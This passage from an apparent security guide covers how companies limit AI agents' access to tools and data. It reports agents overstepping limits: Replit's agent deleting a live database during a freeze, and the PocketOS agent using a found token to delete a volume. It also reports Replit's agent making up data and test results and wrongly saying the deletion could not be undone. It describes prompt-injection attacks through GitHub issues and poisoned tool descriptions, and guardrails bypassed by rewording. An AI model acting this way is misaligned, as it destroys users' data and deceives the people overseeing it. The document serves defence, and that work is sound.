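Full compliance would have done little to limit the theft at Drift, because each company's token already opened only that company's database and the thieves took all the tokens. Narrower permissions would have helped more, since a sales chatbot has no obvious need to read 10,000 support cases. The same is true of Mittwald, whose tokens opened every project a customer had. Cornelißen advises anyone with a similar connection elsewhere to check whether they can limit its token to a single project or to read-only access. If an agency with 30 clients lets an assistant work on one client's website, a thief who steals a project-level token can reach only that site, instead of the 30 sites that the agency's own login would expose.

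### An identity for the agent

If someone steals the token of an agent that uses an employee's login, the thief's queries appear in the logs under her name, just as the agent's do, and an investigator has to work out whether the employee, the agent or the thief made each one. A company can avoid this by giving the agent its own account in the company's directory, linked to the employee it works for. The log can then show that the agent read a record on her behalf. The company can also give the agent fewer rights than she has, or disable it without locking her out.

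A separate identity creates a new problem if several people share the agent. Suppose the agent can read every region's sales figures, and a junior employee who is allowed to see only Scotland's asks it about Wales. If the service checks only the agent's rights, she gets the answer, and the agent is a confused deputy again. The service should allow only what both the agent and the person asking are entitled to, so it needs to identify both on every request.

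The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidance many companies follow, has finished its guidelines on tokens in general but not its work on agents, so companies that want an official standard for agents' tokens will have to wait. The general guidelines, published on 15 September 2026, explain how to issue, verify and revoke identity and access tokens to protect them from misuse (NIST, 2026). NIST wrote them with the US cybersecurity agency CISA for federal agencies and their cloud providers (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*), but a private company can still use them as a checklist for the tokens its agents hold.

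NIST has so far published proposals and commentary on agents themselves. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper issued in February, drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November. The notice still described the project to demonstrate agent identity in practice as "planned". NIST has also begun a series of blog posts. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with design principles. None of these is a standard that a product can comply with. The demonstration project probably won't produce one either, because the NIST centre planning it uses commercially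 available products to build reference designs, which companies can copy or ignore.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

An employee who sees her agent doing something wrong will probably close the window or press stop. That ends the program, but the service will still accept the agent's token until it expires or someone revokes it, so a thief with a copy can keep using it. If Drift's customers had removed the chatbot from their websites on 8 August, the thieves could still have queried Salesforce with the stolen tokens.

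Mittwald switched off the MCP server on 4 November, which stopped the attacker from reading more tokens there. It also had to revoke the tokens he had already copied, because they gave him direct access to mStudio.

Revoking tokens without stopping the agent can also fail. An agent that loses its access token may use a refresh token to get another, so a company has to revoke both, as Salesloft and Salesforce did. Even then, the agent's software may ask the employee to log in again, and an employee who hasn't heard about the incident may well approve.

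Revocation doesn't always take effect at once. Some services check with the issuer each time they receive a token, so they refuse a revoked one immediately. Others check only the issuer's digital signature and the expiry date, which are both part of the token. This is faster, but these services accept a revoked token until it expires. The delay is at most ten minutes for a ten-minute token, but revoking a one-year token might have almost no effect.

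Revoking every stolen token may not lock a thief out, because the thief may have used one to create other ways in or to copy other credentials. Mittwald blocked API keys as a precaution and told affected customers to look for SSH users they hadn't created. It also told anyone who had used the MCP server after 27 October to replace the passwords and keys stored in their projects, such as those for databases and mail accounts. Google gave Drift's customers similar advice about any secrets in their Salesforce records. An AWS key pasted into a support case, for example, doesn't depend on Drift's tokens, so it still works after Salesforce revokes them all.

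## One agent connected to several tools at once

Revoking a token closes one connection, but an employee's agent often has several. Even if each connection passes its own security review, the agent can leak data by reading it through one and sending it out through another. Researchers demonstrated such a leak in 2025 with GitHub, where a single MCP server could both read the data and send it out.

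### From a public issue to private repositories

GitHub hosts software projects in folders called repositories. Anyone can read a public repository and open an issue to report a problem with it, but only people with permission can read a private one. Developers propose changes in pull requests, which are public if the repository is. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent do all of this through its user's account.

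*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents. Its researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one that held a simple game. They opened an issue on the public repository that contained instructions for any agent that read it. The account's owner then asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue and copied information from the private repositories into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read the names of the owner's private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

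```
Public issue (a stranger's text) ---+
                                    +---> Agent ---> Public pull request
Private repositories ---------------+
```

In Invariant Labs' attack, the agent read private repositories and then wrote to a public one within a single request. A developer might want an agent to do either, so each call looks normal in a log, and a monitor would have to notice the sequence. Invariant Labs stressed that the server's code had no flaw, so GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server alone. The application asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The harm was limited only because the researchers had attacked their own account.

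Invariant Labs recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, monitoring its calls, and limiting it to one repository per session. The last rule, which the company's product can enforce, would have stopped this attack. It would also stop a developer's agent from copying a fix from one of her repositories to another.

In August, GitHub (2025) responded by scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords and keys, and blocking those that contained any. It warned that this would not stop leaks of other data, and the scan would have missed the salary in the demonstration. In December, GitHub (2025) introduced Lockdown mode, an optional setting for public repositories that hides text from the agent if its author doesn't have permission to change the code. This would have kept the agent from seeing a stranger's issue. GitHub also began removing invisible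 characters and hidden formatting from issues, which doesn't help against visible instructions. Users could already make the server read-only, which would have prevented the pull request.

The same path appeared again in July 2026 in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs an agent automatically in response to events in a repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma Security, which had found ForcedLeak, tested a workflow that read newly assigned issues and answered them in public comments. The workflow could also read the organisation's private repositories, so a stranger could make it leak private data just by opening an issue and waiting. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change of wording got past them.

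Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to the agent's configuration. This is fair, because an agent that answers public questions rarely needs access to private code. But an administrator could easily approve such a configuration, since permissions to read code and to post comments both seem low-risk. According to Forkast, GitHub responded by describing the risky configuration in its documentation.

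### Counting the paths

A reviewer can find such combinations by listing the sensitive sources each agent can read and the outlets through which data could reach an outsider. With *m* sources and *n* outlets, there are *m* × *n* paths to review.

Suppose a salesperson's agent can read the CRM, read and send her email, and open web pages. Opening a page can send information out as well as bring it in, because the page's address can carry data to whoever runs the site, as it did in EchoLeak.

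| What the agent is connected to | Sensitive sources | Outlets | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM only | CRM | None | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Email only | Mailbox | Sent email | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Web reader only | None | Web requests | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| All three | CRM, mailbox | Sent email, web requests | 2 × 2 = 4 |

Three separate reviews would reveal only the path from her mailbox to sent email. The other three paths exist only because one agent has all the connections. If she adds a file store that can create public links, there will be three sources and three outlets, which make nine paths. Adding a team chat that includes people from other companies brings the total to sixteen. Removing one outlet would then close four paths.

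Something still has to move the data along a path, such as a mistake by the model or text from a stranger. In the agent with three connections, that text can arrive through the CRM's web form, an incoming email or a web page. Each of these can start a leak along any of the four paths, which gives an attacker twelve routes.

Counting the paths gives a checklist but doesn't measure risk. Emailing the customer table is far worse than leaking one line of a message through a web address, though each counts as one path.

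In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 publicly listed MCP servers and tested the suspicious ones. They confirmed 487 tools that bring in outside text, 406 that read private data and 190 that can send data out. The last two groups alone form 77,140 possible pairs. No company would connect all these tools, but nobody could list every dangerous pair in advance. The true numbers are probably higher, because about 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers couldn't easily get.

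Of the 370 servers with at least one such tool, 359 offered only one of the three abilities, and two offered all three. A company that checked each server for all three abilities would therefore approve almost all of them.

The researchers then built ten chains, each with one tool of each kind, mostly from different servers. They put instructions on a page or in an email and had an agent read that page or email, with the application set to run tools without asking. Nine chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection, and the agent had little reason to use them together. So *m* × *n* overstates how many paths an attacker can easily use.

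The leak rate also depended on the model. In a further test with one chain, DeepSeek-R1 leaked data in 45 of 60 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. This is encouraging, since all four models came out in 2025. But as with Databricks, 75 failed attacks are too few to show that a model is safe, and the researchers didn't adapt the wording of the attacks to each model.

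### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Counting paths is tedious for a company with hundreds of agents. A simpler way to decide which agents to look at first is to check for the lethal trifecta, the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication that exposed Copilot. GitHub's MCP server has all three by itself.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that MCP makes the problem worse because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources. When one company's product has all three ingredients of the trifecta, that company can block the route by which data leaves, as Microsoft did with Copilot, but nobody can do this for a set of tools that an employee has combined. Willison therefore tells users to avoid combining the three ingredients. He also distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks.

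Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something in another system, such as a customer's record. Willison's third ingredient covers only communication, so the trifecta is a test for data theft, while Meta's rule also covers damage. But Meta's rule is more permissive in one way, because it allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions or it is supervised in some other reliable way.

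The difference matters for a CRM agent that reads web enquiries and updates customer records but can't send anything out, because it has no email or web access and its answers can't contain links or images.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads strangers' enquiries | Yes | Yes (A) |
| Reads customer records | Yes | Yes (B) |
| Third property | No, because it can't communicate externally | Yes, because it can overwrite records (C) |
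| Result | Not open to this kind of theft | Needs supervision |

The Rule of Two gives the better answer here. A planted enquiry could make the agent replace the phone number of every customer in Scotland. No data would leave the company, but its sales staff couldn't call those customers until somebody restored the numbers.

The trifecta check may also be wrong to rule out theft. Many CRMs send automatic emails that include fields from a record. If the agent copies another customer's contract terms into the attacker's own record, and the CRM includes that field in its standard reply to new enquiries, the attacker receives the terms even though the agent has no tool for sending anything. A reviewer therefore has to count these emails as an outlet.

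The company could make the agent comply with Meta's rule by removing any one property. Without A, the agent would see only the fields where a visitor picks from a fixed list, not the free text. Without B, it could open the new enquiry but no existing customer's record, which suits an agent that only sorts enquiries. Without C, it would propose changes for an employee to save, which suits an agent that has to match enquiries to existing customers.

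Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it might research a subject on the web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. The order matters because the web text stays in the model's context. If the agent could communicate externally again in the same session, it would have all three properties at once.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own errors or against a user who approves a warning without reading it.

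### When a tool's description changes the agent

Both tests depend on a company knowing what its connections do. But an MCP application gives the model the descriptions of all connected tools together, so one server's description can contain instructions about another server's tools.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that a malicious tool can change how an agent uses a trusted one. The researchers connected Cursor, a popular coding application, to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious server whose only tool added numbers. The adding tool's description included instructions about where to send email. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the message to the attacker's address and didn't mention the change. The attack works even if the agent never uses the adding tool, because the tool's description only has to be in the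 context. A log of tool calls could therefore show only the trusted email tool.

In another test, the description made the agent read private keys on the user's computer and send them to the malicious server as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call but didn't show the whole argument.

Any MCP server that an outsider runs is an outlet, because its operator receives whatever the agent sends in a call. If the salesperson's agent already has the CRM, email and a web reader, and she adds a calculator run by an outsider, the number of outlets rises from two to three and the number of paths from four to six.

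A server can also become dangerous after a company approves it. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull". Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which a finance team's agent connects to a list of approved suppliers, an email account and an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details. The team approves the outside service's server without a security review. Later, a developer changes the description of its tool but not the name or the summary that users see. The new description tells the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and include a summary of them in its next request. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the analyst receives a plausible answer and the invoice summary goes to the attacker.

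Microsoft's scenario has no named victim, but Microsoft reports that the underlying techniques were used in 2026 against a growing range of business agents. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that such a change is hard to notice because the tool's description is free text that MCP doesn't validate and most monitoring systems never display.

### Approving servers and their combinations

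Pinning guards against tool descriptions that change after approval. When a company approves a server, the application stores a hash of each tool's description and schema. It computes the hashes again whenever the server sends its list of tools. If a tool's hash has changed, the application blocks that tool until someone reviews the new text. If the server runs on the company's own computers, the company can also pin the server program to a specific version.

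Pinning would stop the attack in Microsoft's scenario, but the operator of a remote server could still change the program without changing its description, or keep data that the agent is supposed to send to the server. Pinning also wouldn't stop hostile instructions in the server's answers, because the answers are different every time.

Microsoft recommends a company-wide list of approved servers and publishers, with a named owner for each outside server. Administrators should turn off the setting that allows every tool on a server and select only those an agent needs. They should also review changes to a tool's description as carefully as changes to the agent's instructions.

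Agents shouldn't be able to add tools to the list themselves, because a hijacked agent could add one that sends data out. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, McKerchar suggests letting the agent propose a new tool in a pull request that only a person can approve.

An approved list that names only servers still doesn't show which ones are combined on the same agent. A web reader is harmless in this respect on a marketing agent with no private data, but it adds two paths on an agent that has the CRM and a mailbox. The list should record which agents may use each server, and someone should recount the paths whenever an agent gains a source or an outlet.

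Loading fewer tools also shrinks the model's context, which usually makes the model cheaper and faster to run. GitHub found that loading three to ten of the most used tools, instead of its default sets, cut the context they took up by about 60% to 90%.

### Separate agents for separate duties

A company could split the salesperson's agent into three. One would read the CRM and have no outlets, another would read the web and have no private data, and the third would handle email. This would reduce the number of paths from four to one, leaving only the path from her mailbox to sent email.

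That works only if the agents stay separate. But the salesperson may want an email that mentions a customer's order history and news from the customer's website, which requires the agents to share information. If they share it as free text, the three closed paths reopen, with an extra step.

Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives a formal way to find such links. Two agents can influence each other if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as two-way even when one agent only gives the other tasks, because the answer can bring back injected instructions. This cautious model of what could happen gives a reviewer a list of handovers to inspect, but it doesn't show that an attack would succeed.

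The company can make a handover safer by limiting what passes through it. The web agent could return only a customer's number of employees and an industry from a fixed list. An attacker who controls the website could make those values wrong but couldn't fit an instruction into them. The CRM agent would then draft the email, and the salesperson would read it and send it herself.

The restrictions also make the agent less useful to her. The draft can't mention that the customer has just opened a factory in Leeds, because it has no field for that, and nothing goes out while she is asleep. McKerchar, who calls the risk "the architectural cost of usefulness", has seen trials fail because the company restricted its agents so much that they were no longer useful.

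Lockdown mode has a similar drawback. Public software projects receive many bug reports from people who can't change the code, and an agent that can't read those reports isn't much help in sorting them. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) found that the mode could also block an issue whose writer probably had permission to change the code. The tester wasn't a member of the project, so the server couldn't check the writer's permissions and refused to show the issue.

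Staff who find the approved agents too limited may connect tools through personal accounts, as many did with chat assistants, and then nobody reviews the combination of tools.

How much inconvenience is worthwhile depends partly on how common attacks are. McKerchar notes that the best-known examples are still research demonstrations. He also cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. That is enough to justify removing connections an agent doesn't need, since doing so causes almost no inconvenience. For example, the agent that answered public issues on GitHub could have done so without access to private repositories.

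The choice is harder for an assistant whose job is to combine private records with outside news and write to customers. Asking the salesperson to approve each message is probably worth the delay if there are five a day. With two hundred a day, she is unlikely to read them properly, and the company would do better to remove one of the tool connections.

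## Agents that change or delete data without an attacker

Removing a tool connection can stop a leak, but an agent can also do serious damage inside a system it needs for its work. It may overwrite a customer's address or delete a whole database by mistake, with no attacker involved. Data loss prevention (DLP) products don't help in these cases because no data leaves the company.

### How many tools can change things

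*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub for projects described as MCP servers and added those listed by Smithery, which gave 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars, and anything that wasn't a real MCP server with clearly listed tools, which left 19,388 servers.

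A language model then sorted their tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

Action tools made up only 36% of the published tools. To estimate use, Stein counted monthly downloads for the 3,854 servers with figures in two public software registries. The share of action tools, weighted by downloads, rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter post about the same study, gives 24% as the starting figure. Neither version explains the difference, but the post probably used earlier data, since several of its other figures stop at January 2026.

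Most of the growth came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. These count as action tools because they click and type, but agents also use them just to read pages, so the share of agents' work that changes anything is probably lower than 65%.

### Why downloads and calls differ

Companies that count actual tool calls report much lower shares. Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira, says nearly a third of the calls to its MCP server are writes, meaning they create or change something. Composio, which connects agents to other companies' apps, reports in *Agents @ Work* (2026) that 93% of agents' actions in one week of November were reads, 2.6% created something, 2.6% updated something and 2.0% deleted something.

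Stein counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose a developer installs a server with six tools that change files and four that read them, and her agent then reads 950 files and edits 50. Action tools account for 60% of use by Stein's method but 5% of the calls. The download figures also leave out servers that a company hosts itself, because nobody has to download them. One of these is Atlassian's, which handles over five million calls every working day.

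The gap between Atlassian and Composio probably reflects different kinds of work. In Composio's data, agents make 108 reads for each change in calendars, 21 in CRMs and only 1.8 in customer support systems. People use Jira to record work, so a high share of writes there is unsurprising.

Downloads are still useful for judging blast radius because they show what abilities people are giving their agents. An agent that mostly reads data can delete a database with its next call. In research by Anthropic that Cosmic summarises, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, but if that rate applied to Atlassian's traffic, it would mean about 40,000 irreversible actions every working day.

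### Replit's agent deletes a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software from requests in ordinary English. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

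Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent doing development work had deleted production data, the data that a live service depends on. The agent therefore already had access to that data while it was writing and testing code, without having to find a password, and the freeze did not restrict that access.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, and Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried it despite the agent's advice and got his data back. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* adds that the agent had reportedly made up data and test results. After a failure like this, a company should ask the hosting service, not the agent, what data is recoverable. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is also unreliable, because a model generates explanations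 of its behaviour the same way it generates any other text.

Masad promised better rollback and separate databases for development and production. With that separation, an agent that has no login for the production database can destroy only test data, even if it ignores a freeze.

### PocketOS loses its database in nine seconds

The best-documented case of 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Both its founder and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* reports that on 24 April a Cursor agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with login details. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a customer's data at Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete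 anything.

To do this, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume contained the production database and the backups that Crane knew about.

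The next morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway also keeps off-site backups in case of disasters such as a data-centre fire.

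Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Railway's Abdelwahab lists narrower types of token but concedes that the company's process didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token allowed far more than managing domains.

They also agree that Railway carried out the deletion immediately. At the time, Railway waited 48 hours before deleting a volume through its website, so that users could undo the deletion, but it did not delay requests sent directly by software. It now delays both.

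One of the agent's written rules forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule didn't cover a request to Railway. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| What could the system reach? | The live database, during development work | Everything in the Railway account, through a token in a file |
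| Whose text or mistake steered it? | The agent's own mistake, against instructions | The agent's own mistake, while fixing a login problem |
| Which control could have seen the harm? | A permission check in the database | A confirmation step at Railway |
| What limited it? | Rollback | Railway's off-site backups |

### Overeager agents and honest mistakes

Agents cause this kind of damage in two ways that call for different remedies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent as overeager if it understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve, and as making an honest mistake if it misjudges what an action will affect. The PocketOS agent apparently did both. It was overeager in using a token it had found elsewhere, and it seems to have mistakenly assumed that the volume belonged only to the test environment.

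Anthropic has logged similar incidents among its own staff. In one, a user asked Claude Code, its coding agent, to "cancel my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. Clearer names might prevent that mistake, but they wouldn't stop an agent from using a password it happened to find, so a company also has to keep such passwords out of the agent's reach.

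Nobody knows how common these failures are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security products, counts 188 cases without an attacker. That count can't give a failure rate without the number of agents in use.

### Limits in a prompt and limits outside the model

A company can reduce the risk by limiting an agent to the tools its task needs. The company can list the permitted tools in the prompt or use software to hide the others from the agent. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared the two methods on 200 tasks designed to tempt a model into using a forbidden tool. In one task, a data analysis agent received a message from someone who claimed to be the finance chief and demanded an urgent $5,000 refund.

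Each model did the tasks with no guidance, then with a prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others. In the last condition, a proxy between the model and the MCP servers removed forbidden tools from the tool list before the model received it. The proxy also checked each call, in case the model tried to use a tool that wasn't on the list. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

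| | No guidance | Limits in the prompt | Limits enforced by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design and would be the same for any model. The figures for limits in the prompt are probably too high for ordinary use, because the test forced the model to choose a tool every time. Uppala also ran a test in which models could decline, using 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't fulfil. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases, with or without the proxy. Qwen made no call in 86% of cases with the proxy, but in only 35% with the prompt. Written limits can therefore work much better with one model than with another. These are all small models, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current ones.

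Compared with the written limits, hiding tools with the proxy raised Llama's success rate on permitted tasks from 78% to 82% but lowered Qwen's from 61% to 49%.

Hiding tools also doesn't limit what a permitted tool can do. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tested agents that handle trade documents containing protected fields. These fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the prompt stated the restriction, but in none when software enforced it on the tool call. In a separate test with hostile requests, models leaked protected data in 56 of 219 trials with written limits and in 54 of 219 with unneeded tools hidden. Hiding tools probably made little difference because the tool the task required also returned the protected data.

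Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose hiding a risky tool from an agent until the agent needs it and is authorised to use it. An agent summarising an email, for example, can't see the tool for sending one. If the user wants a reply, that tool appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

Their method also favours safer ways of completing a task. It gives each possible route a score and chooses the lowest:

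score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Reading has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1 and an irreversible one 4. A route's score is its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, and lower is better. The company sets λ according to how cautious it wants to be. At PocketOS, deleting the volume took one step with a risk of 4. A safer route might have been to read the configuration, ask Crane and correct the login details, which is three steps with a total risk of 1. Deletion scores better than this route when λ = 0 (1 against 3), but worse when λ = 2, the study's default (9 against 5).

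In tests with seven models, the method prevented injected text from triggering the risky tools it targeted, and agents could still complete tasks that needed those tools. The protection failed when the injected text could forge the authorisation. The method also doesn't stop an agent from using an authorised tool on the wrong record.

None of these filters would have protected PocketOS if the agent had kept its command line. The agent sent the deletion request with `curl`, a common program for making web requests, so a tool filter that permitted the command line would have let the request through. This gap matters more as general-purpose tools spread. Stein found that servers for open-ended work, such as browsing the web or running any code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. For agents with such tools, the service itself has to refuse the action, and whether it does depends partly on how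 much the token allows. Enforced limits can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got beyond a restricted test environment.

### Read-only access and dry runs

A read-only login keeps an agent from changing or deleting data, even if the agent has a command line, as long as it can't find a login with write access. Composio's figures imply that about 21 of every 22 CRM calls are reads, which a read-only login would allow. But it could block far more than one task in 22, because a task may take 21 reads and then need a single update.

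A company can give its agents read-only access by default and provide a second login when a user asks for a change. If a salesperson wants to know which customers haven't ordered since spring, her agent needs only the read-only login. If she then asks it to mark those customers as inactive, the company's software can issue a second login that can edit only the customer status field.

Before a large change, the software can do a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. Suppose the salesperson asks her agent to delete duplicate contacts. She can check the list if the dry run finds 12, but if it finds 3,900, something has gone wrong, and the CRM could refuse to continue without her approval. The real run should then delete exactly the contacts on the list, because repeating the search may also delete contacts that someone added in the meantime.

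Railway's website had a similar feature that collected changes and showed them to the user before applying them. It didn't help PocketOS because the agent bypassed the website, so a dry run needs to be mandatory for every route to the data.

A list of files can also be misleading. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, after a user had told it to change only a test copy. The cause was a Windows directory junction, a folder that points to another location. Files reached through the junction would appear to be inside the test folder, so a list of them might have looked harmless. The number of files would probably have been a better warning.

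### Backups the agent can't delete

PocketOS lost the backups stored in the deleted volume but kept its off-site backups, so a company should check whether any login available to its agent can also delete its backups.

Cross reports that on 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was using Claude to renumber pages when it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He was able to recover them because Claude couldn't reach the version history in Dropbox. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* describes a production that apparently lost "hundreds of days" of work and postponed its premiere.

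Cancelling a delayed deletion is easier than restoring a backup, but it works only if someone notices in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than enough. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, the same delay ends on Sunday evening, before most staff are back at work.

Wrong edits are often harder to repair than deletions. Suppose an agent incorrectly changes 300 customers' phone numbers in March and nobody notices until June. Restoring the March backup would also undo three months of correct changes. The CRM needs a history of each field that records who changed it, so the company can reverse only the agent's edits.

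Restoring data also can't undo everything that happened while it was missing. PocketOS got its data back, but the rental firms had spent a Saturday without their bookings. A backup can't recall an email or reverse a payment either.

### How carefully people read approval requests

A company can require a person's approval before an agent takes a step that nobody can undo. This reduces the worst damage the agent can do, but only if the person reads the request.

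Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the software replaced one ordinary request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

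The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so an engineer guarding her company's database would probably do better. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. But the artificial environment doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, because the conditions were the same at the start.

This is a good reason to ask for approval less often. If an agent makes 1,000 calls a day with Composio's mix of actions, requiring approval for every change would mean about 70 requests. If 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, requiring approval only for those would mean about eight requests, which a person could reasonably read.

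Anthropic's alternative is to have another model check each action and block dangerous ones. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their routine approval would have helped very little. The check does worse on overeager actions, where the agent is trying to be helpful. In an earlier test on 52 real examples, it missed 17%, often because, according to Anthropic, it treated a vague request from the user as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

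People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they dislike its design, so the gap doesn't measure how much more often they notice danger. But they can at least see from a plan what the agent is trying to achieve. A useful deletion request would include the database's name, whether customers depend on it, and whether anyone can restore it.

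The approval also has to come from a person. Having to type "DELETE" into a box makes a person pause, but an agent can type it too. Crane wants services to require confirmation that an agent can't complete, for example by text message or email. Email wouldn't work for the salesperson because her agent can read her mailbox, so her company should send the request to a device or account that the agent can't open.

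## Checking tool calls for sensitive data

A person can properly read only a few approval requests a day, but software can inspect every tool call. Companies have therefore begun to move data loss prevention (DLP) from the chat box, where it checks what staff paste, to the traffic between agents and their tools. Microsoft is adding such checks to Purview, its suite of data protection products. Other companies sell MCP gateways, which are proxies that carry an agent's tool traffic and can check calls to tools from many makers.

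### One request, five checkpoints

Suppose a company pays a printing firm to post renewal letters to its customers. A salesperson tells her agent, "Send the printers our Scottish customers whose contracts end in March." The agent finds 400 customers in the CRM, emails the list to the printing firm and reports back to her. The company could check for sensitive data at five points.

| Checkpoint | What it contains | What a check can do |
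|---|---|---|
| Her prompt | One sentence, with no customer data | Block or redact anything sensitive she pastes in |
| Arguments of the CRM query | The fields and the filter the agent chose | Refuse a query that has no filter or asks for contract values |
| Result of the query | 400 customer records | Remove fields or whole records before the model reads them |
| Arguments of the email | The list and the recipient's address | Block the email or remove fields from it |
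| Final answer | A sentence saying the agent has sent the list | Remove customer data, links and images |

A DLP product that checks only the prompt would find nothing here, because the records first appear in the result of the CRM query. If software removes the contract values at that point, a hijacked agent can't leak them, and the company that runs the model doesn't receive them either. The arguments of the email tool call are the only place where a check can compare the data with its destination. A check on the final answer comes too late to stop the email, but it could still stop an attack like EchoLeak, which sent data out through an image in the answer.

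Redacting results limits what the agent can do, because it can't use data it never receives. If the software removes every postal address, the printers get a list they can't use. The software could instead replace each address with a code and restore the address once it has approved the recipient. That works when the agent only has to copy the addresses, but not when it has to group customers by town.

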